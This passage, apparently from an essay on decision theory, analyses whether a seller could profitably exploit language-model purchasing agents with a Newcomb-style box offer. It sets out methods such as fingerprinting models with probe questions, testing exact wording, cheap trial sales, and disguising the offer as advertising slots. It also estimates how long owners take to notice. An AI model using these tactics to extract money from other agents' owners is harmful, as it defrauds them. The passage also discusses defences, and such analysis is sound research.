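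The bots' owners could have foreseen their losses by reading the Salmonella token's code, and Timber Hill could have worked out the weakness from its own program. But anyone who knew of such a weakness would have reason to fix it under any decision theory, including CDT, because the fix would cause later trades to go better. These cases show that predicting programs can be profitable, but none shows a causal reasoner buying a box that he knows is probably empty.

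### What a seller would need today

A seller would need to meet several conditions to make the Adversarial Offer to an AI agent. The table compares a model with published weights and known instructions, a model that the seller can question only through its developer's interface, and an agent whose owner keeps its instructions private. The third group can include agents that use either kind of model.

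| Condition | Published weights | Interface only | Private instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller knows which agent is buying | Yes, if it identifies its model and version | Yes, until the developer changes the model | Only from earlier dealings |
| Her test uses the same inputs as the sale | Yes | Mostly | Only for the offer itself |
| She predicts better than chance | Very likely | Very likely | Likely after some sales |
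| The buyer believes that the boxes are filled | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| The buyer reasons causally and doesn't randomize | Uncommon, but she can test for it | Uncommon, but she can test for it | Unknown |
| The stakes exceed the cost of prediction | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Losses don't change the buyer's behaviour | Until its owner steps in | Until its owner or developer steps in | Until its owner steps in |

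**Knowing the buyer.** A seller can't tell from published weights who is using them. The Oslo traders had the same problem, since they learned they were dealing with Timber Hill only when the first trade of each series went through. A seller who meets many agents could send each one a few harmless questions and compare the answers with those of known models. Identifying the model this way would be easier than identifying the instructions its owner has added.

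The seller writes the offer, so she can use the same words in the test and the sale. Small changes in wording can matter. When Nemotron 3.5 Lightning answered without reasoning in Foster's matching-pennies game, it chose an action 48 percentage points more often if the action's label was Z instead of W. A seller who changes a label between the test and the sale could therefore lose her advantage. Private instructions or a stored memory, which she wouldn't see, could also change the agent's choice.

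Foster's version of the game with equal prizes resembles a choice between two equally priced boxes. When they could reason before answering and played the side that wants to match, all six models nearly always chose the action listed first. Gemma 4 did so in all 1,440 replies, and the three commercial models did so in 348 to 355 out of 360. Someone who knew only the order of the list would have predicted their choices correctly at least 96% of the time. With two boxes and that accuracy, a seller could earn more than 90 cents per dollar.

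The result is only a rough guide to the offer. A buyer of boxes is like the other player, who wants to avoid a match. Foster's models also played for imaginary money and weren't trying to outguess a seller who had told them about her prediction. Still, the seller needs to be right only slightly more than half the time, and she can test her accuracy on the offer itself before she sells anything.

If an agent's instructions are private, she could start with boxes that cost a cent and hold a three-cent prize. If the agent took the first-listed box ten times in a row, she would have learned its habit for at most 20 cents, and could then raise the price. Larsen did something similar with Timber Hill's program. The method fails if the agent behaves differently when more money is at stake, or if its owner notices the price change.

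A buyer may suspect that both boxes are empty, but this is easier to disprove with software than in a shop. The seller could use a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out by fixed rules. She deposits $3 and publishes a short code computed from the name of the full box and a long random number. The code hides which box is full but prevents her from changing her choice later. The buyer then pays $1 and names a box. If she doesn't reveal a valid choice within an hour, the contract gives him the $3, whichever box he named.

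The buyer therefore knows that one of the two boxes wins, even if he doesn't trust the seller, so a causal buyer still has his usual reason to buy. The contract only prevents the seller from cheating, so it doesn't change her profit.

The hardest condition to meet is finding a buyer that reasons causally, since most recent language models appear to prefer evidential reasoning. Nobody seems to have published a test of the offer itself. The agent also needs permission to buy a box of money. A company that sends an agent to order printer paper has no reason to allow this, so a seller would have to build the same structure into something the agent normally buys. For example, she could sell two advertising slots at the same price and send the good traffic to the one she expects the agent not to choose.

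An ordinary purchasing program might act like a causal buyer without any theory of causes. For example, it might estimate a slot's value from a record of every slot offered, including those nobody bought. Half of all the slots offered had good traffic, so the program would value each one as if it had an even chance of good traffic. A program that used only its own purchases would find that three-quarters of them had bad traffic, and would stop buying. The program's behavior depends on which data the programmer chose, and the programmer may never have heard of Newcomb's problem.

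If running a copy of the buyer costs one cent, the seller needs to be right only 50.5% of the time on a $1 box. Preparation would be her larger expense. If finding a suitable agent, testing offers and writing the contract cost her $5,000, she would need to sell 20,000 of the $1 boxes, at a profit of 25 cents each, to recover it.

### How long would the owner keep paying?

An orthodox causal buyer would keep buying even if he remembered his losses. When he finds a box empty, he learns that the seller predicted him correctly, which he already thought likely. At least one box in the next offer will still look worth more than its price, even after a hundred losses. But his owner, who sees only the account balance, would probably change the program.

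With a $3 prize and a seller who is right 75% of the time, the buyer loses an average of 25 cents per purchase, with a standard deviation of about $1.30. After about 108 purchases, the expected total loss reaches twice its standard deviation, a common sign that the losses aren't just bad luck. By then the seller has earned about $27 on average.

The seller could choose a prize just over $2 and sell to a buyer whom she predicts less well. The table shows what she would earn before his expected loss reached the same level:

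| Accuracy | Purchases | Seller's total profit |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | About 10,000 | About $200 |
| 60% | 96 | About $19 |
| 75% | 12 | $6 |
| 90% | 2 or 3 | About $2 |

A seller who predicts more accurately makes more per sale but is detected sooner. An owner who checks his accounts only once a year would lose much more, and one who reads the terms of the offer might stop the sales at once.

The seller does better if many owners use the same model. Foster warns that an opponent who learns the habits of one agent may be able to exploit others that run on the same model with similar instructions. The KataGo attack also worked on other strong Go programs without further training. If the seller earned $27 from each owner before that owner noticed, she would need about 185 owners to recover $5,000. With boxes at $100 each, two owners would be enough, although owners tend to look more closely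 at larger payments. According to a Financial Times report republished in AmCham Norway's *Norwegian Day Traders Cleared of Wrongdoing*, Larsen traded against Timber Hill for some time but attracted attention after placing bigger orders while, by his own account, "bored in Florida".

Casper argues that a weakness in an advanced AI's decision theory, which he calls an Achilles heel, could persist because it seldom causes trouble in ordinary use. Training might therefore not remove it before someone exploited it. But a seller who exploited it often enough to make a good living would cause frequent losses, which would give the developer a reason to train it away. The KataGo results suggest that removing it might take several attempts.

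### The case for "first time"

The philosopher Arif Ahmed, whom Neal quotes, called Newcomb's problem with a 90% accurate predictor a "science-fictional situation that never has faced and never will face any real person". Neal thinks a version with a less accurate predictor is feasible, but that practical, ethical and financial reasons will probably prevent anyone from staging it.

Those reasons are much weaker when someone sells boxes to a software agent. The seller can run the agent's program instead of deceiving human participants, and she makes a profit, whereas Newcomb's predictor gives money away.

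A copied program can also plausibly be predicted well. The claim that CDT agents are unpredictable implies that no deterministic program with known source code can follow CDT, which Oesterheld and Conitzer find unsatisfactory. A language model's answers can vary between runs, but Foster's results suggest that the variation is often too small to protect it from exploitation.

People could copy and inspect programs long before language models existed, as in the keno case of 1995. But language models have widened the range of offers that a program can accept. Timber Hill's program could respond only to orders for shares, so nobody could have offered it two boxes and explained how a predictor had filled them. An agent that runs on a language model can read an unfamiliar offer in plain English, compare the options and decide whether to pay. A seller can now present Newcomb's problem to a buyer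 that she has already tested on the same wording.

### The case against it

Someone who can predict an agent usually has easier ways to make money than selling boxes. A seller with a complete copy of a negotiating agent can take almost the whole gain from an ordinary sale, whatever decision theory the agent follows.

Even a seller who wants to use boxes would earn more by hiding her prediction. Suppose one agent in ten reasons causally and the rest reason evidentially. If she explains the offer, only the causal agent buys, and she earns an average of 25 cents for every ten agents she approaches. If she doesn't mention the prediction and lets them believe each box has an even chance of holding $3, all ten expect to gain 50 cents and buy. She then earns an average of $2.50 if she predicts them equally well.

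In the Adversarial Offer, the seller can tell the buyer everything, and the buyer's own decision rule still recommends buying. This is an advantage because hiding the prediction would often be dishonest and might be illegal. Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* reports that openness also helped the Oslo traders. A seller who wanted to stay within the law might therefore prefer the Adversarial Offer to a hidden one, although she would still have to consider gambling and consumer law. But a lawful seller can also use a copy of an agent to bargain over a price, which may earn her hundreds of dollars from a single sale.

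The owner can also defend against these offers easily, by telling the agent not to buy boxes from people who have predicted its choice or by giving it a random number tool. In Foster's game with equal prizes, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 used such a tool in 96% to 100% of decisions without being told to randomize. The seller could punish agents she expects to randomize by leaving both boxes empty, but she would then have to give up the smart contract above, and with it the guarantee that persuaded the buyer.

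Inspectable AI systems therefore seem to make these offers practical for the first time only in a limited sense. A seller can now offer two boxes to a general-purpose buyer whose choice she has tested in advance, which was hardly possible with earlier programs or with people. She no longer needs an extraordinary predictor, but she does need an agent that reasons causally, has permission to make the purchase and belongs to an owner who won't notice the losses. Nobody seems to have shown that such agents are common enough to make finding them profitable.
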